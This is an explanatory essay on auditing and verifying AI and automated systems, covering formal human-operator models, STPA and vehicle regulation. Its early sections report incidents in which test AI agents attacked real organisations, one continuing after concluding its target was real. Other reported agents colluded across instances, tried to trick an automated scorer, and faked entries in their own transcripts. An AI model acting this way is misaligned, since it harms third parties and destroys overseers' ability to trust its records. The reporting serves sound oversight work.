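| The instructions wrongly ruled out internet access | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the statement was false |
| Four runs attacked the same organisation | Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real web address |
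| The earliest breaches took place in April | Staff began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own |

A verifier could have found the open connection by examining the test environment alone. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. But the remedy depends on the organisations, because a misunderstanding about who secures the network can recur in the next environment even after this connection is closed.

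Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor measure of how the models would behave elsewhere, because four of the six runs used the same scenario with the same unlucky name. Those four are no more independent than several drone flights with the same wrong map. If Irregular had picked another name, the count might have been two.

The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some of them continued. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, and its actions affected 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models respond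 better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Both may have contributed, and the company has an interest in the answer, since a badly configured test is easier to fix than a model that knowingly attacks real targets. Outsiders need the transcripts to judge for themselves. In July, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By October, METR was investigating the incidents, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

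Meta attributed a similar case in August to a partner's misconfiguration. A verifier could confirm from an action log that a connection was open, but the log would look the same whether the partner had ignored Meta's instructions or Meta had never given any. To assign responsibility, the verifier would have to see what the two companies had told each other.

### The time between a breach and a warning

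The delay before an affected organisation hears about a breach is the time staff take to discover it plus the time they take to report it. For Anthropic's earliest breaches, discovery took roughly three months, from April to 24 July. Notification took three more days, including a weekend, although Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations by 30 July. Neither of the other two had noticed anything, so their own monitoring had not made up for Anthropic's late discovery.

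Late discovery calls for better monitoring, but late notification calls for a rule about who must inform whom and by when. An outsider can calculate the total delay from the dates of the breach and the warning, but only the company's internal records can show how much of that delay came before the breach was discovered.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, and notification came months later. The agent's log can show when the access happened, to the minute, but not whether staff missed an alert, took weeks to understand it or argued about whom to tell. A proof or test of the agent would not have shortened the delay, because the delay was organisational.

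### Investigators inside OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, in the company's largest incident. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

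The investigators reconstructed most of this from roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. They could also infer that the agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, wanted to learn how its automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser goal.

Other causes lay with people. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough budget to run for days. The agents also took assignments from one another. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. The investigators did not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope.

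That scope consisted of seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine researchers in some depth, mostly to understand the agents and the data. They had inside access but, by agreement, still treated much of the organisation as a black box. The Decoder describes a fuller kind of investigation that METR had proposed earlier. Investigators would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes, which could take weeks or months.

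#### When the agent can alter the record

The investigation also showed that transcripts can be unreliable evidence. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had faked, so that the transcript recorded one command when the agent had run another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. The surveillance drone does not try to edit its flight log, but if an agent can edit its own, the verifier needs a log on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

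The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts chosen by a search for signs of intrusion. On their third visit, it gave them a broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They checked how complete the data was by tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

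### Access outside the box

Casper and colleagues argue that audits of AI systems need more than black-box access, and they distinguish several kinds of access. The right-hand column shows how these apply to the Anthropic breaches.

| Access | What the auditor receives | Possible use after the Anthropic breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen requests | Test whether the model attacks a realistic target |
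| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Estimate how close the model came to stopping |
| White-box | Full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to retrain it | Look for signs that the model internally treated the target as real |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Read what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed about the network |

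Outside-the-box access gives auditors some view of the organisation, which white-box access to the system does not. Casper and colleagues argue that it helps auditors design better tests, gives them clues about where to look, and lets them trace a problem to its source. For example, an auditor who learns that a narrow group of people rated a model's training answers knows which biases to test for. Documents can also show whether a developer discovered a risk and chose to accept it. Developers may be less willing to take such risks if they know that an auditor will read the documents.

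Most of what they list is written material, which may describe a procedure that nobody follows. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, by the evaluation company Apollo Research (2026), argues that how a company runs a model can matter as much to its safety as the model itself, for example whether monitoring covers every use inside the company and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would be one of the evaluators, and three people who co-wrote the 2024 paper worked there. The Anthropic case still supports the argument, because the false statement in the models' instructions came from a failure between two groups of people.

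### Cost, secrecy and comparability

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box tests. These tests give concrete evidence about the actual system, whereas a document may only describe what the developers intended. They also work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry less risk of leaks. The paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than their title might suggest.

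It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong. The version inside a company may run without the public filters, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. (Mythos 5 made the reverse mistake and took the real internet for a test.)

Deeper access is expensive, and it is of limited use if nobody has time to read what it provides. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

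Secrecy is a harder problem because the information a company most wants to protect may be what an auditor needs. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's own servers, work in a secure room on site and sign confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. Confidentiality measures protect information from competitors, but they don't settle what an auditor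 may publish.

Outside tests also make companies easier to compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that evaluators disclose the system they tested, its tools, their methods, their resources and how they checked the results. With those details, another tester could repeat the work on a rival's model. Nobody can repeat an interview in the same way, and a company with few reported problems may have shown its auditors less. Evaluators could run the same black-box tests at every company and use the deeper access to explain the results.

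### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November that it had agreements with four organisations.

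| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | OpenAI chooses the staff it may speak to and can withhold information |
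| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and examine, among other things, whether models try to undermine the company's controls while OpenAI's own staff are using the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter stay of six weeks. Apollo's access to flagged behaviour and intervention records is unusual because those records concern how people respond to the machine. Outsiders could not tell how many hazards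 the remote staff had caught for robotaxis, but Apollo may be able to make that estimate for the models it studies if the records are complete.

#### Who may the evaluators talk to?

Critics object that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

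The restriction on interviews is serious. Random interviews could find an employee who knows that an alert went unanswered, just as random questioning could expose the clerk who approves flight plans unread. If the company chooses whom the evaluator may question, the evaluator could have no chance of finding that employee. An employee with something awkward to report may also stay silent if the employer must be told before the conversation takes place.

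Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators while agreeing that it does not meet the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

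METR has better terms at Anthropic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Apollo may also explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights allow auditors to tell readers which parts of the company remained a black box, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting any audit.

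The companies still choose who evaluates them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay Accenture for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims that evaluators then publicly confirm or refute. For example, a developer might claim that its staff review every serious alert within an hour. Evaluators with access to the alert records could check this claim much as they would check a norm in the Glass Box method. They could also find out whether "review" meant reading the transcript or just closing the alert.

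### From pledges to law

All of these arrangements are voluntary. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers also signed an accord at the White House agreeing to independent outside review, but they kept considerable control over what reviewers see. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

After an incident, a lawsuit can force a company to reveal some of what happened inside it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the company's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. The state might support the incident count with action logs. To prove the claim about culture, it will need internal messages, documents and testimony, which a court can order a company to produce.

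An audit law, such as the one Illinois has adopted for AI developers, can make outside review mandatory. The scope of the audit determines how much the verifier sees. An auditor who receives only the written safety policy can check that the company has one. To check that staff follow it, the auditor also needs the alert records, the contractors' instructions and the right to question employees whom the company did not select. Financial auditing in the United States offers a precedent, since registered auditors follow common standards and must by law avoid conflicts of interest.

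## What does modelling the people add, and what does it cost?

Auditors learn about an organisation by reading its records and questioning its staff. A verifier can go further and model how the people act, and sometimes why. For an operator at a control panel, researchers write the model in a formal language, and software checks it together with the machine. For a whole organisation, analysts usually map who controls whom and work out by hand how that control could fail.

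### Task models

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews several kinds of operator model. One kind, the task model, describes what people do without explaining why. It breaks an activity into smaller ones, down to single actions, and states when each can happen. For the officer who authorises drone flights, the actions might be to open the plan, compare its boundary with the official map, decide, and record the decision.

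One of their examples is a driver with a simple cruise control. The car travels along a highway where traffic merges halfway and a traffic light stands at the end. The task model lets the driver keep to a chosen speed, speed up or slow down for merging cars, and respond to the light. The requirement is that the car is never moving at the junction while the light is red. Model checking found a sequence that breaks it, shown here with invented speeds:

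1. The driver reaches 45 miles per hour and switches on the cruise control.
2. Another car merges, so the driver accelerates to 55 to get ahead of it and stays at that speed.
3. The light turns red, and the driver takes a foot off the accelerator.
4. The car slows to 45, the cruise control holds it there, and it passes the red light.

The cruise control works as designed, and the driver does only what the task model allows. An unrestricted driver would also violate the requirement, but the software might then report a case in which the driver simply accelerates through the red light. The task model rules out that case and leaves a failure that could happen to an ordinary driver.

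A basic task model contains only correct behaviour. To study mistakes, researchers let the modelled operator skip, repeat or misorder actions. Software can generate these errors automatically, and Bolton and his co-workers used this method to find problems with a radiation therapy machine and a pump for pain relief. However, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. If an operator can skip or repeat any of ten actions, there are 20 ways to make one error, 180 ways to make two and 960 ways to make three. The analyst therefore limits the number of errors, and the proof does not cover an operator who makes more.

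### Cognitive models

A cognitive model adds the operator's goals and knowledge, so it can also explain an error. Bolton and colleagues describe a model of a customer at a cash machine. The customer's main goal is to get cash, and a secondary goal is to get the card back. The model lets the customer stop once the main goal is achieved. Using a theorem prover, software that helps to construct proofs, the researchers showed that the customer could take the cash and leave the card behind. They then changed the machine so that customers had to take the card before receiving any cash, and proved that the new design did not have this problem.

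The same kind of error could affect the drone. Suppose a technician disables the geofence for a ground test. Once the test is complete, the technician has achieved the main goal and may forget to switch the geofence back on. A task model with inserted errors could reveal this omission too. The cognitive model also explains why the technician is likely to forget the last step, which suggests that the drone should not let the technician finish the test until the geofence is on.

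Cognitive models are harder to build than task models, and some suit only one job. For example, one model of air traffic controllers divides their work into scanning the display, classifying what they see, deciding and acting. Analysts can use it to find which stages could lead a controller to miss a conflict between two aircraft, but they can't use it to study a drone planner.

### Mode confusion

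A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to search for it. The verifier models both the machine and the operator's beliefs about how it behaves. Software then runs the two models side by side and reports any sequence of events after which they don't match.

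Rushby and others applied the approach to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) describes the underlying problem, which Palmer reported in 1995 after flight simulations. The autopilot changed mode automatically, and the pilot then did something that cancelled the planned climb to a set altitude.

In one example, a simplified autopilot has three relevant states. When the pilot arms its altitude capture function, the aircraft should level off at the target altitude.

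| Autopilot state | What happens without the pilot | What happens if the pilot changes the climb rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, capture armed | Starts levelling off near the target | Keeps climbing, capture armed |
| Levelling off | Settles at the target altitude | Climbs again, capture off |
| Climbing, capture off | Climbs past the target | Keeps climbing, capture off |

The pilot's mental model is simpler. In it, an aircraft with capture armed will level off at the target unless the pilot deliberately cancels, and the climb rate affects only how soon it gets there. The verifier requires that whenever the pilot believes the aircraft will level off, the autopilot is not in the state "climbing, capture off". The software finds this trace:

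| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms capture at 5,000 feet | Climbing, capture armed | The aircraft will level off |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | The aircraft will level off |
| The pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing, capture off | The aircraft will level off |

The aircraft now climbs past 5,000 feet, perhaps towards other traffic, while the pilot expects it to stop.

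A verifier who compared the autopilot with its design specification would find no fault, because the designers intended every change of state. If the pilot's actions were unrestricted, the autopilot would violate the requirement "the aircraft never climbs past its target", but so would a good autopilot, since pilots must be able to cancel a capture on purpose. Comparing a model of the autopilot with a model of the pilot distinguishes deliberate cancellations from accidental ones.

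Once engineers know about the confusion, they can write a requirement on the machine alone, such as "only the cancel button turns capture off", and prove it for every pilot. Here the verifier needs the mental model to discover the requirement but not to enforce it. The alternative is to teach pilots about the exception, but work by Javaux, described by Bolton and colleagues, casts doubt on this remedy. Javaux modelled an operator who knew everything necessary about an autopilot, then let the rarely used knowledge fade. The modelled operator became confused in rare conditions.

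Verifiers can find some of these problems without modelling anyone. Harrison and Campos checked whether an infusion pump's display always showed one of three messages while the pump was delivering medicine. The check failed because pressing a function key during delivery replaced the message. Such a check can find a condition that could confuse a nurse, but it can't show whether a nurse would be confused, since one who has just pressed the key might remember that the pump is running.

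A related method models what people know about reaching their goals. Bredereke used it to study a telephone with call waiting. A caller talking to a sick friend can normally put the friend on hold, call an emergency number, and switch between the two. But some telephone systems do not let callers put an emergency call on hold, so the caller cannot pass the emergency worker's instructions to the friend. Both features work as specified, so the verifier finds the problem only by modelling what the caller expects to be able to do.

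### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Operator models usually cover one person or a small team at an interface and seldom include the manager who gives an officer too many flight plans to read. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, can include that manager. It treats safety as a control problem in which people and machines give commands, receive feedback and act on their models of what they control.

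Older methods mostly start from failed components. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from each component. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe an accident that such methods can miss. A spacecraft's landing legs produced false signals when they extended, and its software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were sensitive, as intended, and the software followed its requirements, which did not mention the false signals.

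Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps. The drone's authorisation loop shows how they work.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts choose the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision or an invasion of privacy. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a drone inside a restricted zone, and decide where the system ends.
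2. **Model the control structure.** The officer controls the flight by authorising or refusing it. The plan, the official map and past debrief reports provide feedback. The head of the unit controls the officer through procedures, training and workload, and may receive little feedback beyond the number of flights.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask how each command could cause a hazard if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
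4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why someone might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

For the command "authorise", the third step could produce these results:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The officer gives it | The plan's boundary crosses a restricted zone |
| The officer does not give it | A drone stays on the ground while a missing person needs help |
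| The timing is wrong | The officer authorises the flight before the day's airspace changes arrive |
| It lasts too long | A morning authorisation remains valid after a new restriction starts at noon |

In the fourth step, the analysts look for causes throughout the loop. They might find these explanations for why a drone flies with a boundary that crosses a restricted zone:

| Part of the loop | Possible cause | Possible requirement |
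|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The map on the officer's screen is a month old | The lock rejects approvals based on an outdated map |
| Beliefs | The officer thinks the planner checked the boundary, and the planner thinks the officer will | The procedure names the person who must check |
| Decision | The officer has 200 plans to assess in an eight-hour shift, or 2.4 minutes for each | The unit limits the number of plans per officer |
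| Effect | The officer refuses the plan, but the lock accepts yesterday's authorisation | Each authorisation opens the lock for one plan only |

A verifier who treats the people as a black box can take the requirements on the lock and prove "one authorisation, one plan" whatever the operator does. Checking the workload limit requires records of who assessed which plans, and checking beliefs requires talking to the officer and the planner. STPA therefore helps to identify what an outside check should cover and what it cannot.

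STPA can reveal that a clerk who approves plans without reading them would be dangerous, but it does not show whether a particular unit has one. A control structure drawn from the procedures alone would show the clerk reading every plan.

#### Does it find more than component-based methods?

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. She developed a rival method, so she has an interest in this conclusion.

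The available comparisons support her but are not strong. Kim, in slides on applying STPA to subsea equipment, summarises two of them:

- In a 2006 study of a US missile defence system, two people used STPA for three months on a system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. They found so many flaws that deployment was delayed for six months.
- In a 2014 study, Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft. It found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, along with additional scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and dangerous interactions.

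Kim gives no count of the hazards in either case. The missile defence study also lacks a control group. Two capable people who spent another three months on fault trees might have found some of the same flaws. A better test would give the same system to equally experienced teams, have each use a different method, and compare the hazards each team found with the problems that later appeared in service.

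STPA also does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so an analyst who finds 300 scenarios needs other evidence to decide which to fix first.

### The costs of modelling people

#### More states to check

Adding people to a formal model multiplies the number of states that software may have to explore. If a machine has 1,000 states and each person has 50, the model can have up to 50,000 states with one person and 125 million with three. Researchers call this the state explosion problem, and physical quantities such as speed and position make it worse. Bolton and colleagues reported in 2013 that methods for such quantities could handle about six at most, and a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions already use all six.

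A restrictive operator model can sometimes reduce the work of verification. Bolton and Bass found that adding a task model could make a large system model smaller, because the software no longer had to explore commands the operator would never send. This may not hold for several operators, because their actions can interleave in many ways.

#### Possible errors without probabilities

A formal model may show that an officer can miss a faulty plan, but it usually can't show how often. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* compares 12 entries in the literature on formal human models. Only one handles probabilities, only three can represent what people believe, and none does both. None comes with an integrated set of tools.

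The belief models also tend to make people too logical. In standard logics of knowledge, a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, so a pilot who knew the autopilot's rules would never be surprised by it. One group used a logic with degrees of belief to analyse the crash of Air France flight 447, and reproduced the official finding that the pilots did not believe their displays just before the crash. Their analysis shows that the logic can describe a known accident, but not that it would have predicted one.

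In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe attempts to model people as non-deterministic or stochastic processes. A non-deterministic model lists what a person might do, and a stochastic model adds a probability for each choice. They caution that both kinds must handle the variation in human behaviour, and that a model learned from data depends on the quality of the data and the features of behaviour the model includes.

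For example, a stochastic model might assume that the officer catches each faulty plan with a probability of 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing two faulty plans in a row is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But an officer who catches every faulty plan on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, because of exhaustion, has the same average, and the chance of missing two on the same day is 10%.

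#### Few people, many operators

It is also hard to find out what operators believe. Researchers have built mental models from questionnaires, and some have let people operate a simulation of the machine to see whether they behave as the task model predicts. Small samples leave a lot of room for error. Even if 20 randomly chosen pilots all hold the same belief about an autopilot, up to 14% of all pilots could believe something else, at 95% confidence.

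Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's warning that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in their heads. A finite list of states can therefore look more precise than the belief it represents. For example, a pilot may have no settled belief about what happens when the climb rate changes during a capture.

#### False confidence

A wrong model of the people is dangerous because a proof based on it may not cover what the real people do. As before, *M* is the machine and *H* is the real people; let *H*′ be the model of them. A proof that covers Traces(*M*, *H*′) applies to the real organisation only if Traces(*M*, *H*) ⊆ Traces(*M*, *H*′). An unrestricted operator model always meets this condition, but with a more specific model, someone has to show that the real people never do anything the model leaves out.

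If a model includes only officers who compare each boundary with the official map, a verifier might prove that no flight enters a restricted zone, but the proof would not cover the clerk. The proof would in effect be a contract with a more detailed assumption than usual.

Operator models are more trustworthy when they reveal a problem than when they appear to rule one out. If a model is wrong, a failed check may be a false alarm, but engineers can examine the failing trace and ask operators whether it could happen. A passed check gives engineers no such trace to check with operators.

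Most existing models also concern people working with automation that performs a limited set of tasks. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* finds much less work on systems that make their own decisions. For these systems, a verifier may have to model the operator's beliefs about the machine and the machine's beliefs about the operator. General-purpose models of human thinking exist, but the survey calls them brittle and unsuitable for systematic verification.

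### Social identity, trust and values

Some researchers want to verify social matters that earlier operator models left out. Their proposals differ greatly in how much they have demonstrated.

#### Social identity in an evacuation

*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) models a rescue robot that finds a fallen person during an emergency. The robot can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional responder. Survivors who feel that they belong to the same group as the victim are more likely to agree, so the robot estimates this sense of belonging from cues such as what the survivor says.

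Software then looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost that still meets a safety requirement:

minimise E[cost], subject to P(reach *G* with cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*

*G* is the goal, such as getting help to the victim, *B* is a limit, such as a maximum time, and *p* is the required probability of success. Suppose a survivor agrees to help with probability 80%, a refusal takes one minute, and a responder needs three minutes to arrive. With a five-minute limit, the robot can ask the survivor first, because a responder called after a refusal would still arrive within four minutes. If the limit is three and a half minutes and *p* is 95%, the robot has to call the responder at once.

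Lestingi and colleagues tested the approach in 4,000 simulation runs. With 800 evacuees and nine responders, evacuation took about as long as when the robot always called a responder, but the robot called responders less often. Evacuation was also somewhat faster than with an earlier system based on social identity. When the numbers of evacuees and responders varied more widely, most differences were negligible.

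The model's predictions of whether help would arrive in time had precision and recall above 93%. However, Lestingi and colleagues had trained the part that estimates social identity on 100 runs of the same simulator. The result therefore shows that the model fits the simulator, but real crowds may behave differently. They acknowledge this and plan to use data from real situations.

In another of their tests, the outcome depended on the stated requirement. When the robot only had to complete a rescue, its strategy did not consistently improve a child victim's chances. Those chances rose substantially when the researchers made prioritising the child an explicit goal, although rescues took slightly longer.

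#### Trust and stakeholder values

Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, proposes "participatory verification", in which the people a system affects help to write its requirements, challenge its assumptions and interpret the results. It responds to what the paper calls "certification theatre", where a system meets its formal requirements without addressing people's concerns. Participatory verification resembles the interpretation stage of the Glass Box method but continues through the verification itself.

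The paper also proposes a logic for how trust changes. One formula requires a user's trust to eventually adapt, in line with agreed criteria, whenever the user takes in new evidence about a system. This is sensible because a user should rely less on a system that has just failed. But like "the drone eventually returns", the formula has no deadline, so a monitor could never report a violation. Other formulas require explanations to be "comprehensible" without defining a test for this, which leaves stakeholders to do the hardest part, defining that test.

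A third element assigns each participant a share of responsibility for an outcome, with the shares adding up to 1. If a drone enters a restricted zone, the planner might receive 0.5, the officer 0.3 and the head of the unit 0.2. The notation makes this judgement explicit, but the verifier still needs evidence about the organisation to choose the numbers. Salehi Fathabadi illustrates the proposal with vehicles at a junction and does not claim to have implemented or tested it.

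Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, turns values into measurements with limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the organisation has to respond, for instance by adding human review or returning to an earlier version of the software. One measure of human autonomy is

*A* = 1 − *N*<sub>auto</sub> / *N*<sub>total</sub>

*N*<sub>auto</sub> is the number of decisions made without meaningful human review, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the total number of decisions. In a hospital triage example, *A* must be at least 0.8.

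The score depends on what "meaningful" means. A unit where the clerk approves all 200 plans unread scores 1 if a click counts as review and 0 if it does not. The formula is easy to monitor only after someone has decided what counts, which requires looking at how the clerk works. Basir describes the approach as monitoring and intervention, and does not claim to formally guarantee that the system will always stay within its limits.

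### How vehicle regulators combine the two approaches

Regulators of automated vehicles can both test the machine and study the organisation. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argue that technical measures alone cannot make the risk of automated driving tolerable. They recommend work at three levels: technology and human factors, management and operations, and regulation and governance. The lowest level covers both the machine and its operators' tasks, so an engineer who follows it must account for the driver.

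UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, which sets the ten-second takeover time, already combines both approaches. Authorities test the car's behaviour, and the manufacturer must show that it has a safety management system, meaning processes for identifying risks, assigning responsibility for them and learning from incidents.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems would extend this. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote planned for June. It combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a structured argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after approval. Each type of evidence can reveal problems that the others may miss:

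| Evidence | What it can reveal | Case described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Track and road tests | Faults in how the vehicle responds | Uber's car kept losing track of where a pedestrian was heading |
| Safety management audit | Missing supervision or risk assessment | Uber's test division had no formal safety plan |
| Monitoring in service | Problems that appear only in everyday use | A power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance |

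The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly sets requirements for both the vehicle and the companies behind it. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This entity must be of good repute, have sufficient financial resources and be capable of meeting its obligations.

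The Act provides for licensed operators for journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, which could bring remote staff under the regulator's scrutiny. It also makes withholding certain safety information an offence and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Employees may be more willing to explain what happened to these inspectors than to someone looking for a culprit.

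The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, which will largely determine how closely regulators examine an operator's control room. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to allow small commercial pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

An audit of safety management may still approve good procedures that staff do not follow. Monitoring can check whether they follow them. Burton and McDermid recommend looking for gaps between what engineers predicted and what happens in use, and those predictions can include ones about people. If a company assumes in its safety argument that remote staff answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds, but according to its records they answer only 80% in that time, the regulator knows that the company's model of its staff is wrong.
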